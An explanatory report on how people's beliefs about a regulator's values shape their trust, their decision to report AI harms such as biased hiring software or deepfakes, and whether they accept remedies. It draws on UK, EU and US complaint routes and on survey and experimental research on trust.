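# How the perceived values of regulators affect trust in the enforcement of AI harms

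## How an AI harm reaches a regulator

An AI harm is damage to a person from the use or output of an AI system. Examples include unfairly low hiring scores for women, a sexual deepfake (an AI-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act), and a benefits agency's demand for a debt that its software miscalculated. A regulator is a public body with legal power to investigate and penalise. Two examples are the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

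Regulators cannot watch every hiring decision or uploaded image, so they often learn of a harm only when somebody complains. Complaint-led enforcement, which relies mainly on such reports, depends on whether the people harmed report it and whether they accept a remedy (removal of the content, a corrected decision, money or an apology) if someone later offers one. What people believe about a government, including whose side they think it is on, may sway both decisions.

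Many people have encountered an AI harm they could report. In *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a research body, described a survey of 3,513 UK residents that it ran with the Alan Turing Institute. Two thirds (67%) had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times, most commonly false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). People can usually see these harms, at least eventually, but many other AI harms leave no visible sign.

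### From a rejection to a remedy

In an invented case, Ruth, who lives in Leeds, applies to a retail chain for a job as a payroll clerk. Software scores her CV below the cut-off, and the company sends a standard rejection. The software marks down gaps in employment, and Ruth has one because she spent three years at home with small children.

Ruth has to notice the harm, but a rejection looks the same whether or not the process behind it was fair. To tell the difference, she would need comparisons that she cannot make. In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources*, which describes tests of two AI recruitment platforms. It reported that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and that generic AI-written CVs beat human-written ones even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. The testers could see this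 because they submitted CVs repeatedly, whereas Ruth applied only once.

Then she has to learn that software was involved. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that employers must do more to tell candidates this. Public awareness of such uses of AI is low. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 18% knew of AI in welfare benefits assessments, while 93% had heard of driverless cars. Suppose Ruth is lucky and finds a line about automated screening in the company's privacy notice.

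Ruth then has to decide where to complain. She could describe what happened as sex discrimination, as a misuse of her personal data or as a fault in an AI product, and each description tends to lead to a different office. People who pick the wrong office may get a letter referring them elsewhere, and some will give up at that point.

If Ruth finds the right office, she has to judge whether a complaint is safe and worth the trouble. It will take some evenings, and it may put her name in front of a company she hoped to work for, in a trade where payroll managers know each other. She has to weigh this against the chance that the regulator will act, and the public information on that is not encouraging. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported that the ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in 2025 and issued only a handful of fines. Two campaign groups it quoted put the average over six years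 at fewer than seven fines a year. Fines are a rough guide to what complainants get, since a company may correct its records without being fined. Still, Ruth might read those figures and give up without having any view of the ICO's values.

If Ruth goes ahead, she will probably write first to the retail chain that rejected her. Since June 2026, every organisation in the UK that handles personal data has had to offer people a clear way to complain, acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). People still have the right to go straight to the ICO, according to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In most cases, though, the ICO will send them back to the organisation, according to *New complaints process required by the Data (Use and Access)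 Act* (2026) by another firm, Trethowans.

The ICO then investigates some complaints but not others. Under its *Data protection framework*, staff assess each complaint and record some "for information purposes only, without further investigation". According to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*, twelve complaints about one organisation within a month prompt the ICO to look in more detail, for instance for a pattern. If Ruth complains alone, the ICO may only log her complaint, but it would look more closely if eleven other rejected applicants complained in the same month. Her prospects therefore depend partly on whether other applicants trust the ICO enough to complain.

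Finally, somebody may offer Ruth a remedy. The company might have a person reread her application, pay her £200, or apologise. She can accept, or she can refuse and go to court, go to a newspaper, or drop the matter. She may refuse because she suspects that the regulator settled on terms that suited the company, or because she thinks £200 is too little for a lost job.

### Enforcement that needs no complaint

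Regulators have other ways to find harms. They can inspect a company, demand its records, or require it to commission an audit, as New York City's hiring-tool law does for bias in recruitment software. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. On 11 November 2026 it chose automated decisions in recruitment, including AI screening of candidates, as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027, which can go ahead without a complaint from an applicant. The ICO also chose the subject of its work with employers, but the employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that the work was "not an audit or investigation".

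An audit can catch what Ruth could never see, because the auditor can compare thousands of scores. It costs far more per case than opening a letter, and the regulator has to choose whom to audit. The EDPB's action, for example, will cover only the countries whose authorities opt in. Where regulators find most harms through audits, public trust matters less for finding them, though it still matters when the regulator brings people an offer. Most systems use both audits and complaints. The EU's rules let its AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that enforces part of the EU's AI law, act on its own initiative or on a complaint.

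### Who takes complaints

The United States has no single AI regulator. If Ruth had lived there, she could have gone to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, or to a similar state or city agency. The FTC takes reports from consumers. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request, and victims can now report platforms that fail to do so to the FTC. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs them to a dedicated website. The victim asks the platform first and turns to the government if that fails, much as in Ruth's case.

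In the EU, the main new route is the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk. Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*) lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against the law. The complainant need not be the victim, so a charity could complain on behalf of people who are afraid to. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

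That right, set out in Article 85, has applied since 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed many of the Act's duties through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 85 among the exceptions. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also shows the general date unchanged.

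The duties that someone like Ruth would complain about have not started. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the high-risk rules for employment tools now begin on 2 December 2027. Software already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but an applicant rejected in 2026 probably cannot rely on it, because the high-risk classification does not apply until December 2027 either. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the rules that authorities can already enforce include the bans on certain uses of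 AI and the duties to disclose AI-made content. A ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent became enforceable on 2 December 2026.

In some countries people also had nobody to complain to. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. A year later Denmark had not done so, because the bill that would have set up its supervision lapsed with the general election in March 2026. In the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

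Even where the right authority exists, an outsider could easily miss it. The AI Office alone supervises AI built into very large online platforms and most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It normally supervises the maker of such a system but not the employer that uses it, so one job rejection could involve two offices. The AI Office has four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a referral, but the law sets no such deadline for answering a private person. The Office's fines go into the EU budget, and it can close a case by accepting a company's binding promises to comply. However, when authorities set a fine, they must consider anything the company did to reduce the harm, which gives the company some reason to offer the victim a remedy.

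For now, a job applicant in Lyon or Kraków would do better complaining to the national data protection authority. EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and the 2027 recruitment action will enforce that right.

In the UK, Ruth's data complaint goes to the company first and then to the ICO. A claim of sex discrimination goes to an employment tribunal, a specialist court. Ofcom collects complaints about online platforms, including those that host deepfakes, but does not settle individual ones.

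### Values, trust and three links

Perceived values are what people believe a government or regulator cares about and whose side they believe it is on, whether or not they are right. If Ruth thinks the ICO exists to keep business happy, that belief can stop her from complaining even if every caseworker there would have supported her. Half of the people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey did not feel that current decisions about AI represented their views and values, but the question was about AI decisions in general and did not measure what anyone thought of the ICO.

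There are at least two kinds of trust. Trust in motives is the belief that an authority means well towards people like oneself, and trust in competence is the belief that it can do its job. Ruth might think the ICO means well but is incompetent, or that it is competent but doesn't care about her, and each view would give her a different reason not to go to it. Legitimacy is the separate belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed or helped. Many people who dislike their tax office would still consider it legitimate.

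The reporting rate is the number of harms reported divided by the number that occurred. Suppose a faulty hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people in one year and 10 complain, a rate of 1%. The next year it wrongly rejects 3,000 and 15 complain. Complaints have risen by 50%, but the reporting rate has fallen to 0.5%. A regulator would have a record of the complaints but would hardly ever know how many people were wrongly rejected.

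The effect of perceived values on enforcement can then be split into three links:

1. **Perceived values to trust.** Do people trust a regulator more when they think it shares their values?
2. **Trust to reporting.** Do people who trust a regulator more report more of the harms they suffer?
3. **Trust to acceptance of a remedy.** Do people who trust a regulator more accept what it offers or approves?

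Evidence for one link in this process does not establish the others. An experiment may show that shared values raise trust in an imaginary agency without showing whether anyone would report a harm to it. A woman who despises her government may still report a deepfake because she wants the image removed and knows no other way. Someone who trusts the regulator completely may never complain because she doesn't know that software rejected her. A person can also report a harm to stop it happening to others, then turn down compensation.

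Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain. If moving one point up a ten-point scale of shared values raises trust by half a point, and each point of trust raises the chance of reporting by four percentage points, then one point of shared values raises the chance of reporting by two percentage points through trust. Values might also affect reporting for reasons other than trust, for example if an immigrant fears that a complaint will bring her to the attention of officials who want her deported.

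## Why a regulator's values might affect who comes forward

Four theories explain why Ruth's opinion of the ICO might change what she does about her rejection. The value similarity account comes from research on risky technologies such as nuclear power. The procedural justice and moral alignment accounts come from research on the police. The instrumental account comes from economics and holds that people complain only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of complaining.

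### Shared values

Most people cannot check whether a regulator handles complaints well, and few would spend much time trying. The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in the 1990s that people in this position hardly analyse the institution at all. In Taylor-Gooby's summary of their view in *Social Divisions of Trust*, people find complex risks tiring to think through and rely instead on whether they feel a general sympathy with the institution.

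According to the theory, a person's sympathy for an institution depends on how its values compare with her own salient values. These are her views, in the case at hand, of what the problem is, what matters in dealing with it and which means are acceptable. She guesses the institution's values from how it acts and whom it seems to favour, and trusts it if they match hers. Ruth may think the problem is that software punishes women for having children. If the ICO talks mostly about missing paragraphs in privacy notices, she may conclude that it cares about something else, even though everyone there opposes discrimination.

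Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, proposed that people trust institutions and persons who share their salient values, and that those who trust them see more benefit and less risk in a technology. They tested this by asking students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. A causal model, in which each step explains the next, fitted the answers on all three technologies very well. People who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it, and this tendency weakened when the researchers held trust constant, as one would expect if trust shapes both judgements.

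A good fit does not show which way the influence runs. A student who already likes nuclear power may assume for that reason that the people who run it share her values, and her answers would look much the same either way. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field two decades later, conceded that most studies in the field use surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and called for more experiments. The Zurich respondents were also students at one university, and they judged how risky a product was but did not have to decide whether to report anything. The study therefore bears only on the link from perceived values to trust, and only for institutions quite unlike the ICO.

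Other studies only partly support the theory. *An empirical test of competing theories of hazard-related trust* (Allum, 2007) looked at what people thought of the scientists who develop genetically modified (GM) food. Belief that the scientists shared their values mattered most for how risky people found the food, but belief in the scientists' technical competence mattered too. People may also want something other than similarity. *Are we on the same page?* (Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues) studied institutions in the energy sector and found that people who expected an institution to be less selfish than themselves trusted it more. Ruth might admit that she would favour her own friends when hiring and still want a regulator that would not.

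The theory also assumes that people rely on trust because they lack knowledge, but support for that assumption has weakened. In a separate paper in 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that trust in an authority's competence correlated with perceived risks and benefits only when people felt they knew little. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024) repeated that study with 1,070 people and 33 risks, following a plan published beforehand, and its results contradicted the earlier finding. A further, unplanned analysis suggested instead that people may depend more on powerful institutions when they can do little about a threat themselves. That would fit Ruth, who can read about hiring software but still has no say in how it scores her.

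### Values or general goodwill

A sceptic could reply that people who say a regulator shares their values are only saying that they like it. Someone who likes the government will answer every survey question about it favourably, so a researcher who finds that shared values go with trust has measured the same liking twice.

Two British national surveys allow a rough check. Nick Pidgeon and Wouter Poortinga of the University of East Anglia directed them around the time of a government-funded public debate on GM crops, with 1,536 respondents in 2002 and 1,363 in 2003. In 2002 people rated the government on thirteen statements for each of five risks, including GM food, climate change and radioactive waste. The statements covered competence, credibility, care, fairness, openness and how similar the government's values were to the respondent's own. Taylor-Gooby describes a factor analysis of the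 answers, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to rate alike. It produced only two groups, general trust and scepticism. The scepticism group consisted of three complaints, that the government distorts facts in its favour, changes policy without good reason and is too influenced by industry.

These results count against treating value similarity as a separate ingredient of trust in government. People did not rate it separately from competence or care, so it explains little in these data once general trust is known. The method made this result somewhat more likely, because thirteen statements spread over six topics left few statements per topic to form a separate group. One statement about whose side the government is on, the one about industry, did separate from general trust. Ruth's suspicion that the ICO exists to keep business happy fits with that statement, so a survey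 that asked her only whether the ICO "shares her values" might miss it.

The link between scepticism and trust also varied by class and education. Among middle-class respondents and those with degrees, the more sceptical trusted the government less. Among working-class respondents and those with less education, the more sceptical trusted it slightly more. Taylor-Gooby suggests that some people may keep trusting because they have few other options. If that is right, some people who doubt a regulator's motives will still complain to it, and a low opinion of the regulator will best predict who doesn't complain among those who could hire a lawyer instead.

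Similarity seems to raise trust by itself, at least in journalists. A sceptic could object that people start with an attitude to the issue, for instance that GM food is dangerous, and trust whoever agrees with them. Factor analysis cannot test this, because it shows which answers go together and not which opinion came first, but experiments can. *The role of similarity cues in the development of trust* (2009) reports two. In the first (261 people), readers trusted a journalist writing about GM food more when the journalist's attitude matched their own. In the second (172 people), the match concerned an unrelated subject, and it still raised trust in what the journalist wrote about GM food. A wish to have their opinions on GM food confirmed would not explain that result. The finding may not extend to regulators, who, unlike journalists, have power over the people deciding whether to trust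 them.

### Fair treatment

The psychologist Tom Tyler emphasizes how an authority behaves. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) describe a procedurally just authority as one that gives people a voice, decides neutrally, treats them with respect, and is trusted to be benevolent and sincere. That trust concerns the authority's motives, so the procedural account already includes perceived values. But people infer those values from how the authority treats them and need not know anything about policy.

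*Compliance with the law and policing by consent* (Jackson, Bradford and colleagues, 2012) summarises Tyler's explanation that officials represent a group, such as a nation, and people judge their standing in it by how officials treat them. Ruth would take a curt form letter from the ICO as a sign that she does not count. A caseworker who went through her account carefully could leave her with the opposite impression, even if the answer was no. People who feel respected come to see the authority as legitimate, and then obey and help it more readily. Tyler's American surveys suggest that fairness shapes legitimacy more than effectiveness does.

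The theory fits a roadside police stop better than a complaint to a data protection office. Many people have met the police or know somebody who has, whereas most people harmed by AI have never dealt with the regulator and cannot know how its staff would treat them. Before Ruth complains, she can learn how fairly the regulator treats people only from other people's stories. Once she has complained, fair treatment may matter a good deal to whether she accepts an offer and whether she would ever complain again. It may matter most to people who start out hostile. Jackson and colleagues cite three studies by Murphy and colleagues, on tax, welfare and policing, in which fair treatment predicted compliance and cooperation more strongly among people who questioned the legitimacy of the law.

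Jackson and colleagues also warn of what MacCoun has called "the dark side of procedural justice". Almost all the evidence concerns how fair people think the police are, rather than how they behave. An authority could therefore train its staff in courtesy, win more trust and change nothing else. A regulator that answered every complainant warmly but never investigated a company would score well on perceived fairness for a while.

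### Shared purposes

Tyler treats a felt duty to obey as the core of legitimacy. Jackson and colleagues thought this too narrow for Britain, where the police have long presented themselves as citizens in uniform who act for the community. They added moral alignment, the belief that the police share one's broad sense of right and wrong. In the value similarity account, shared values are a cue people use to decide whom to trust, whereas in the moral alignment account they are part of what makes an authority legitimate.

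They tested this on a survey of England and Wales by the National Policing Improvement Agency, then a government body. Interviewers visited 7,434 people at home, and 937 answered the questions on fair treatment that the analysis needed. To measure duty, they asked whether people agreed with statements such as "You should do what the police tell you, even if you disagree". To measure alignment, they asked whether the local police usually act in line with the respondent's own ideas of right and wrong. Respondents then typed into a computer, out of the interviewer's sight, whether they had ever shoplifted, bought stolen goods, vandalised public property, dumped rubbish or broken traffic law.

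Moral alignment predicted who obeyed the law, even after the researchers allowed for how wrong each person thought the offences were. Neither the duty to obey the police nor the perceived risk of getting caught predicted obedience, and the result on risk counts against a purely instrumental view of obedience. However, the analysis placed only 7% of people in the group likely to admit an occasional offence. If that share held among the 937, the result rests on about 65 people. Jackson (2015), in *On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority*, later found support for both duty and alignment in data from a randomised trial of policing, so the 2012 result on duty may not be general.

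The more serious gap here is between obeying and reporting. Obeying the law often only means not doing something, such as shoplifting, while a complainant has to find an address, write a letter and wait. Alignment could plausibly motivate both, because a person who thinks the regulator shares her purposes may want to help it. But the 2012 analysis did not measure reporting. And when Jackson and colleagues looked at traffic offences alone, neither alignment nor duty predicted compliance, while personal morality and the risk of punishment did. They suggest that people may hardly think of traffic offences as part of "the law". The victim of a sexual deepfake will probably see it as a matter for the law, but a failure to mention automated screening is perhaps closer to a parking offence, and shared purposes may do little to get anyone to report it.

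Jackson and colleagues also describe the opposite state, legal cynicism, which is the feeling that the law does not bind people in one's own world. They suggest that it grows out of repeated experiences of indifference and injustice over a long time, and that someone who feels it may not even think of going to the authorities.

### Weighing up a complaint

The instrumental account does without duty and shared purpose. People compare what a complaint may bring with what it may cost, and a simple rule captures the comparison:

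**Report if p × B > C + r × L**

Here p is the chance that the complaint leads to useful action, B is the value of that action to the person complaining, C is the time and effort complaining takes, r is the risk that the complaint is turned against her, and L is what she would lose if that happened. All five are her own estimates, and all of them may be wrong.

Studies of American workplaces suggest that the right-hand side is often larger. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed workers in shops and food service, 38% of whom had suffered a breach of labour standards. Of the workers who had suffered a breach, 26.5% complained, mostly to their managers, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. The researchers attribute the gap to fear of retaliation, which is the r × L term, and found that unionised workers complained to the government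 about eight times as often. An earlier study, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, compared industries under two federal laws on pay and safety and found that actual compliance explained only a small part of the variation in complaints. The regulator's perceived values may be part of the explanation for the rest, alongside language, job security and ignorance of the law.

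A regulator's values affect the rule most obviously through p. *Tangled Webs of Trust* (Hawkins, 2024), which draws on interviews with members of the public about fracking, separates trust in motives from trust in competence. In the same way, p can be written as the product of the chance that the regulator will want to take up the case and the chance that it will succeed if it tries.

Suppose the same software rejects Ruth and another applicant, Helen, on the same day. The figures here are invented. Both women value useful action at £800 and the effort of complaining at £50, and both would lose £2,000 if word got round the payroll trade and cost them another job. Both think the ICO has a 50% chance of success in any case it really pursues, but they disagree about its values. Ruth thinks it sides with business and puts the chance that it will want to pursue her case at 20%, while Helen puts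 hers at 50%. Ruth also sees a 4% risk that the ICO will be careless with her name, while Helen sees a 1% risk.

| | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of useful action (p) | 20% × 50% = 10% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Expected benefit (p × B) | £80 | £200 |
| Effort (C) | £50 | £50 |
| Expected loss from exposure (r × L) | £80 | £20 |
| Total cost | £130 | £70 |
| Decision | Stays silent | Complains |

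Ruth and Helen suffer the same harm, but only Helen complains to the ICO. Ruth would also complain if she shared either of Helen's beliefs. If she shared Helen's view of the ICO's willingness, she would expect £200 of benefit against £130 of cost. If she shared only Helen's view of the risk, she would expect £80 of benefit against £70 of cost.

In Ruth's case, the ICO would also have to be much more competent to make up for her doubts about its motives. She will complain only if p exceeds about 16%. If she puts the ICO's willingness at 20%, its chance of success would have to rise from 50% to more than 81%. If she put its willingness at 15%, she would not complain even if it won every case.

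Some people would stay silent even when the expected benefit of complaining exceeds the cost. They may find it humiliating to ask a favour of a government they think despises them, or feel that a complaint would lend it respectability. This aversion can be added to the right-hand side as an extra cost, A. Helen's expected benefit exceeds her other costs by £130, so an aversion worth more than that would silence her without any change in her view of the odds. Legal cynicism is an extreme case, in which the person never weighs the costs and benefits at all. A can also be negative, which is how moral alignment would enter the sum. If Ruth felt that the ICO's cause was her own and that helping it was worth £60 to her, she would complain despite her doubts about its chances.

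Aversion matters in practice because it needs different remedies from p and r. A regulator can publish its success rate to correct a mistaken p and promise anonymity to lower r, but neither would help with someone who simply does not want to deal with the regulator.

Beliefs about what other people will do can have the same effect. Suppose the chance of useful action is 30% once complaints reach the ICO's threshold of twelve in a month and 5% below it, and that fifteen applicants have been rejected, some of them like Ruth and some like Helen. If they all expect few complaints, the expected benefit to each is £40, which is less than either woman's costs, so nobody complains. If they all expect a dozen, the expected benefit is £240 and all fifteen complain. In both cases, their expectation proves correct. A reputation for siding with business could therefore keep even Helen from complaining,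 because she would assume that people like Ruth would not complain.

Similar reasoning applies to a remedy. Suppose the company offers Ruth £200 and the ICO calls the offer reasonable. If she trusts the ICO, she will take its opinion as a sign that her claim is weak, and might put her chance of winning £3,000 at a tribunal at 10%. After subtracting £150 for her effort, the tribunal is worth £150 to her, so she accepts the offer. If she thinks the ICO favours employers, she will learn nothing from its opinion. She might then keep her own estimate of 20%, which makes the tribunal worth £450, and refuse the offer. Procedural justice adds a reason to accept that doesn't depend on the amount, which is that somebody listened to her.

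### When a regulator changes

The accounts predict different things when a regulator's priorities or its capacity changes, but not both. A new head or a new government might give the regulator different priorities while its staff, budget and powers stay the same. Or the regulator might get better technicians and faster casework while keeping its priorities.

| Account | New values, same competence | More competence, same values |
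|---|---|---|
| Value similarity | People whose values the regulator has moved towards trust it more, and people it has moved away from trust it less | Trust in motives stays where it was, though confidence in performance may rise |
| Procedural justice | Little changes until staff treat complainants differently | Little changes unless complainants notice more careful and neutral decisions |
| Moral alignment | People who now recognise their own purposes in the regulator become readier to help it, even with poor odds | Legitimacy barely moves |
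| Instrumental | Reports change only if people expect a different chance of action or a different risk | Reports rise among people who think the regulator is at least somewhat willing to help |

The entry on confidence comes from *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), a study of the risks of electromagnetic fields. In its model, trust rests on similar values, confidence rests on past performance, and either can lead people to cooperate. Trust and confidence sometimes interact. According to Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter*, people first judge whether someone intends to help or harm, and that judgement affects how much the person's competence counts. They also suggest that assurances built into a situation can partly stand in for good character. A legal ban on passing on complainants' names might be one such assurance, and it would protect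 Ruth whoever ran the ICO.

The value similarity row implies that when a regulator changes its priorities, some groups should come forward more and others less, so the total number of complaints may hardly change. A researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that values make no difference.

A rise in complaints after a regulator's values change would not settle much either. The value similarity and moral alignment accounts predict it, but so does the instrumental account if people read the new priorities as better odds. A randomised experiment can tell these accounts apart by holding fixed what people believe about the odds and risks while varying the regulator's values. If people who expect the same odds and risks still differ in whether they would report, the aversion term is real.

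It is also unclear whose values people have in mind. Hawkins found that her interviewees' trust in a regulator was tied to their trust in its staff and in the wider political system. People might therefore make fewer complaints to the ICO under an unpopular prime minister, even if nothing at the ICO had changed. Regaining their trust would be harder than losing it, since Hawkins thinks it is probably impossible to rebuild trust within a single project.

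More competence can even reduce reporting. A migrant worker may believe that an agency would pass her details to immigration officers. If the agency buys better software for matching records, it becomes better at catching employers who discriminate, so p goes up. She thinks it also becomes better at finding her, so r goes up too. Deportation is such a large loss that a small rise in r outweighs almost anything the agency could do for her at work.

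## Experiments on trust in regulators

Surveys leave open whether shared values cause trust, but experiments can test this by randomly varying what participants learn about an authority. Random assignment spreads people who already favor or oppose the authority roughly evenly across large groups, so a clear gap in trust between the groups must come from what they learned.

### Advisers who share one's values

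Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, such as hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One source's estimates were typically off by 5% and the other's by 20%. For the first sixteen activities, the students were told the correct figure after each guess, so they could work out which source was more accurate. They got no feedback on the remaining sixteen.

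The students had earlier agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". The researchers also showed them a photograph of each adviser beside a short text giving that adviser's answers to the same statements. One adviser agreed with the student on all five and the other disagreed on all five.

The researchers measured how far each guess leaned towards one adviser's figure and how much trust the students said they had. They expressed both as the better source's share of trust, where 0.5 means equal trust. The share was 0.58 to 0.61 in the guesses and 0.55 to 0.57 in the ratings. Shared values had a separate effect across the two measures. According to the published figures, they accounted for about 6% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and a match in age and sex accounted for about 4%.

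This is better evidence than the Zurich questionnaire that shared values cause trust, because the researchers assigned the advisers' values. The shared opinions had no obvious bearing on the subject, as in one of the experiments with journalists. But the effect looks smaller than surveys suggest. The correlation between stated trust and perceived similarity was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 in two earlier questionnaire studies of a nuclear waste agency. Twyman and colleagues think the wider range of hazards in their study may explain the difference.

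Ruth multiplies the regulator's competence by its willingness to act, so skill counts for little in an agency that doesn't care about her. The researchers reported no interaction between values and accuracy, but their design could hardly have detected one. Some students compared an accurate adviser who agreed with them and a less accurate one who didn't, and the rest compared an accurate adviser who disagreed and a less accurate one who agreed. No students compared an accurate adviser with a less accurate one who had the same values, which is needed to test whether the two factors multiply.

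In their study of three institutions in the Dutch energy sector, Palomo Vélez and colleagues measured people's own values separately from the values they attributed to each institution. They then used response surface analysis to model how trust varied with both. A simple similarity score would be the same whether a person and an institution both cared deeply about nature or both didn't care at all. The analysis found higher trust when both cared a great deal, and also when the institution seemed to care more than the person did. The study compared people who already saw the institutions differently, so it doesn't establish whether perceived values affect trust or trust affects perceived values. If the pattern holds for other regulators, the ICO would lose little trust by seeming more worried about hiring software than Ruth is, but might lose a good deal by seeming less worried.

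### The party in charge

People are more likely to know who the president is than how an official would answer a questionnaire about values. In *Politics of Food*, Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) changed only which president was named. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed farmers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics under Donald Trump, and defended the policy in court under Joe Biden on the same scientific evidence. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell 5,566 Democrats that the EPA "under the administration of" one president or the other had argued that the spraying was safe, and give the same list of scientific arguments in both cases.

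Among those who read about Biden's EPA, 28.6% wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read about Trump's. The Trump group also trusted the EPA's evaluation less. The results were the same whether the text named the EPA or mentioned only a "relevant regulatory agency", so the president's name seems to have caused the difference. Support for the spraying was highest, at 46.9%, in a third group that read about neither the risks nor the EPA's defence. Even a regulator under a president they preferred could not fully reassure people who had just read about a risk. If Ruth has read that hiring software marks women down, a friendly ICO might also have trouble persuading her that £200 is a fair offer.

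The researchers also tested whether distrust changed what people did with money. Participants could share a $1 bonus with a non-partisan group that opposes the spraying. They gave 39.4% of it in the Trump group and 34.3% in the Biden group, a difference of about five cents. Three days later, a seemingly unrelated survey invited them to bid for an $8 gift card that could only be spent on orange juice. The average bids were similar, at $1.69 in the Trump group and $1.61 in the Biden group, and if anything the difference was in the opposite direction from what distrust would predict. The donation gap was widest, at 7.9 percentage points, among people who drank little orange juice, and shrank to a statistically unreliable 2.4 points among those who drank the most. People with more at stake may react less to politics, which would help explain why a deepfake victim might report to a government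 she strongly dislikes.

Democrats may have thought Trump's officials were less honest or less competent, as well as opposed to their values, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these perceptions on trust. It also provides no evidence about Republicans, because the recruitment platform had too few of them.

A president's involvement seems to matter less when researchers ask about legitimacy. In *Legitimizing Agencies*, Feinstein (2024) ran experiments with more than 9,000 Americans, who read about an agency's decision on payday loans, truck drivers' hours or air pollution and rated how legitimate it was. Participants rated decisions as modestly more legitimate when experts insulated from politicians made them. Public participation may also have raised ratings. Greater involvement by the White House had no consistent effect.

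The two results are compatible. Feinstein also found that people can distinguish a policy's legitimacy from their own support for it, so a Democrat might accept that Trump's EPA has the right to decide and still disbelieve what it says. For complaints, this could mean that a change of government quickly damages trust in a regulator's motives but leaves its legitimacy mostly intact.

### Punishing, explaining and apologising

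A regulator might persuade people that it isn't on companies' side by imposing heavy fines. In *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024) tested how enforcement affects trust, as part of TiGRE, an EU-funded project on trust in regulation. They surveyed 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. Each person read about a vegetable grower that used too much pesticide, a bank that missed money laundering and a hospital that let hackers steal patients' data. The researchers varied whether the regulator applied the rules strictly or flexibly, whether it imposed a high fine or gave a warning, and whether it let the offender explain itself. A control group read only about the regulator's role. People then rated whether the regulator was competent, took the public interest into account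 and acted honestly.

Fining an offender instead of warning it raised trust in the regulator by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, and strict rules instead of flexible ones raised it by 0.13. Letting the offender explain itself made no reliable difference overall. Trust also did not differ reliably between participants who learned about enforcement and the control group. For the data protection regulator, a fine raised trust by only 0.07 points, which could be due to chance.

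These effects are much smaller than the differences between countries. Dutch respondents rated their regulators 0.88 points higher than Israelis rated theirs, about six times the effect of a fine. At the invented rate of four percentage points more reporting per point of trust, fining the company would raise reporting by about half a percentage point. The effects were strongest in Israel, where trust was lowest, which is mildly encouraging for distrusted regulators. The researchers suspect that high trust elsewhere left little room for improvement.

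The project also asked people how large a role they wanted government to have in the economy. *Effects of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles on citizen trust* (Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp, 2022) reported that those who wanted stronger regulation trusted both the regulators and the regulated companies more. Value similarity could explain their trust in regulators, since people who want firm regulation share a purpose with a regulator, but a shared wish to control companies would not explain their trust in companies. General goodwill towards institutions would explain both results. The researchers did not assign these views and asked about them only after people had read the three stories, so this is survey evidence, although it was collected within an experiment.

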